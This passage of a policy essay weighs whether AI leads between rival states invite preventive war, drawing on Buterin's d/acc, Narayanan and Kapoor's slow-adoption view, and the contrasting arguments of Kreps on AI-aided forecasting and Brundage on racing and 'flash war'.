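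Calendar time is a poor measure of a lead if progress speeds up. At ten times the present pace, a follower who needed two months to copy each advance would be behind by as much progress as now takes twenty months. The optimists' argument therefore holds only if the followers speed up along with the leader. They might, if they can use the leader's models or build similar tools for their own research. This would be much harder if the leader kept its best systems to itself, which Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous scenario.

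Fast copying can even create a motive to attack. A leader with a small advantage has nothing worth fighting for. But a leader that suddenly gained a large advantage and expected to lose it within months would be in the position Copeland considers most dangerous, strong enough to win now and sure to be weaker later. Burdette and Demelash likewise found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The other powers are therefore protected when the lead stays small throughout, because a leader that expects to lose a large lead soon could act sooner.

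### Whether people can design technology to favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people can choose which technologies to develop faster. He would speed up those that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as secure software, clean indoor air and quick vaccine production. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent without a powerful ruler to protect them.

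In a world like that, a state could fall behind without being at its rivals' mercy, and its neighbours would have less to fear from its growth. This would weaken both the motive for preventive attack and the security dilemma. These conditions would support peace better than equality alone, because equal powers are in great danger if each can destroy the others by striking first.

Buterin is more doubtful about balance among the AI systems themselves. He worries that having many developers, so that none grows far stronger than the rest, would create an inherently unstable balance. Ethereum's users deliberately try to stop any one program from running most of the network. By his account, they brought the leading program's share down from above 70% to under 45%, but only through continual effort. Powers competing for their security could not rely on that kind of public spirit.

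Cybersecurity is the easiest place to examine the claim that wide access favours defence. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, people would find and repair flaws everywhere, and that open software is already safer because more people inspect it. But a flaw can take longer to repair than to exploit. Suppose AI shows the same flaw to attackers and defenders on the same day. If the attackers can use it the next day and a hospital needs 30 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. If the defenders get the AI six weeks early, the hospital can install the repair before the attackers see the flaw.

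Zuckerberg seems to accept this, because he proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems before release. That is sensible, but it makes defence depend on somebody having access first. If the same approach were applied to rival states, the United States would have to help China repair its networks before releasing a model that could break into them, or leave China exposed for a time. China would have reason to see being left exposed as preparation for an attack.

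Many defensive tools also help an attacker. A missile shield protects cities, but a state that trusted its shield might be more willing to strike first. Clean air and vaccines are much more clearly defensive, and fixing one's own software comes close. Tools that search for flaws in any software can be used for defense or attack. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures to rivals' AI weapons, without trying to slow anyone down. All these plans need the defensive tools to be in place before the dangerous ones arrive. If AI advanced too quickly, defenders might not have time to install a safer network even if they had designed one.

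### Whether institutions slow the shift in power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. The last step is slow because organisations have to change their habits, rules and buildings. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around them, which took about forty years.

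Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power it gives anyone. A model that plans supply convoys well is of limited use to an army whose records are wrong or whose officers ignore it. If they are right, a rival's breakthrough would reduce a declining state's chances of winning a war gradually, over many years. In the bargaining model of preventive war, states can reach a peaceful settlement much more easily when the decline is slow than when it is sudden.

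This argument is strong for armies, economies and governments, but weaker where nobody has to reorganize anything. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are already in systems that people use every day, and an attacker could exploit them without first rebuilding a factory. AI research is another exception, because a laboratory can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that everything about AI will be slow, though we can infer little from it about how fast armies will change.

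Slow adoption also undermines part of the case for spreading AI. Giving ten countries the same model would not make them equally powerful if only two had the institutions to use it well. Access would spread long before power did. The result might be peaceful, but much more because change was slow than because power was balanced.

### Fast and visible, or slow and murky

Sarah Kreps hopes AI will promote stability by improving leaders' judgment. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she blames uncertainty about rivals' abilities and limits for the crises of the early nuclear age, including those over Berlin and Cuba. She thinks AGI could serve as "cognitive infrastructure" that helps leaders predict the results of their choices. Before blockading a rival, for instance, a government could use it to estimate the economic damage, the effect on the rival's domestic politics and the risk of a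 wider war.

She expects governments and companies to run their own simulations rather than share one world system that everyone trusts. They would still agree on some common methods for testing and reporting the simulations. If two rivals' systems forecast similar results from the same move, each rival would have a better idea of what the other expected. This is partly why she would shorten the murky period before AGI arrives.

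Better forecasts would help prevent wars that begin in error, but they would help less with the commitment problem, which does not depend on error. A declining state might even learn from an accurate forecast that this year is its last good chance to win. Kreps acknowledges that a government might also trust a wrong forecast.

Her argument depends on rivals letting one another see their progress. She recognizes that this is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since a state that hides its progress while its rival is open may gain an advantage. She thinks fear of catastrophe gives even rivals a reason to reveal their progress a little at a time, and that keeping track of chips and energy use would help.

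In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies that are racing have less time for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax some safeguards if competitors did so. He writes that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Better testing methods account for part of the change, but he thinks competition also contributed, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have known about.

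He also fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which two countries' automated systems respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. A hotline between presidents would be of little use if the conflict escalated before they could talk.

Brundage agrees with the optimists that leads will tend to be small. Companies protect their models too poorly to stop a determined state from stealing them, so he expects other countries to be "not far behind, by default". Unlike the optimists, he concludes that close rivals have a reason to cut corners, because every week seems to matter. Near-equality may discourage a deliberate attack while making an accident more likely.

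The two also expected very different timetables. Kreps thought in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. The acceleration METR found in 2026 makes Brundage's forecast look more accurate than hers, but it doesn't confirm his date. If change comes that fast, governments may not have the years they need to build shared simulations and learn how far to trust them.

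Kreps and Brundage are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Kreps supports moving fast only if rivals can observe it. Brundage wants common safety standards and ways to check compliance, starting with the large data centres that outsiders can already find. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in neither country losing control of its AI. Kreps and Brundage would both have reason to dislike the race as it stood in late 2026, because it was moving quickly and even METR could publish only part of what it had learned about Anthropic.
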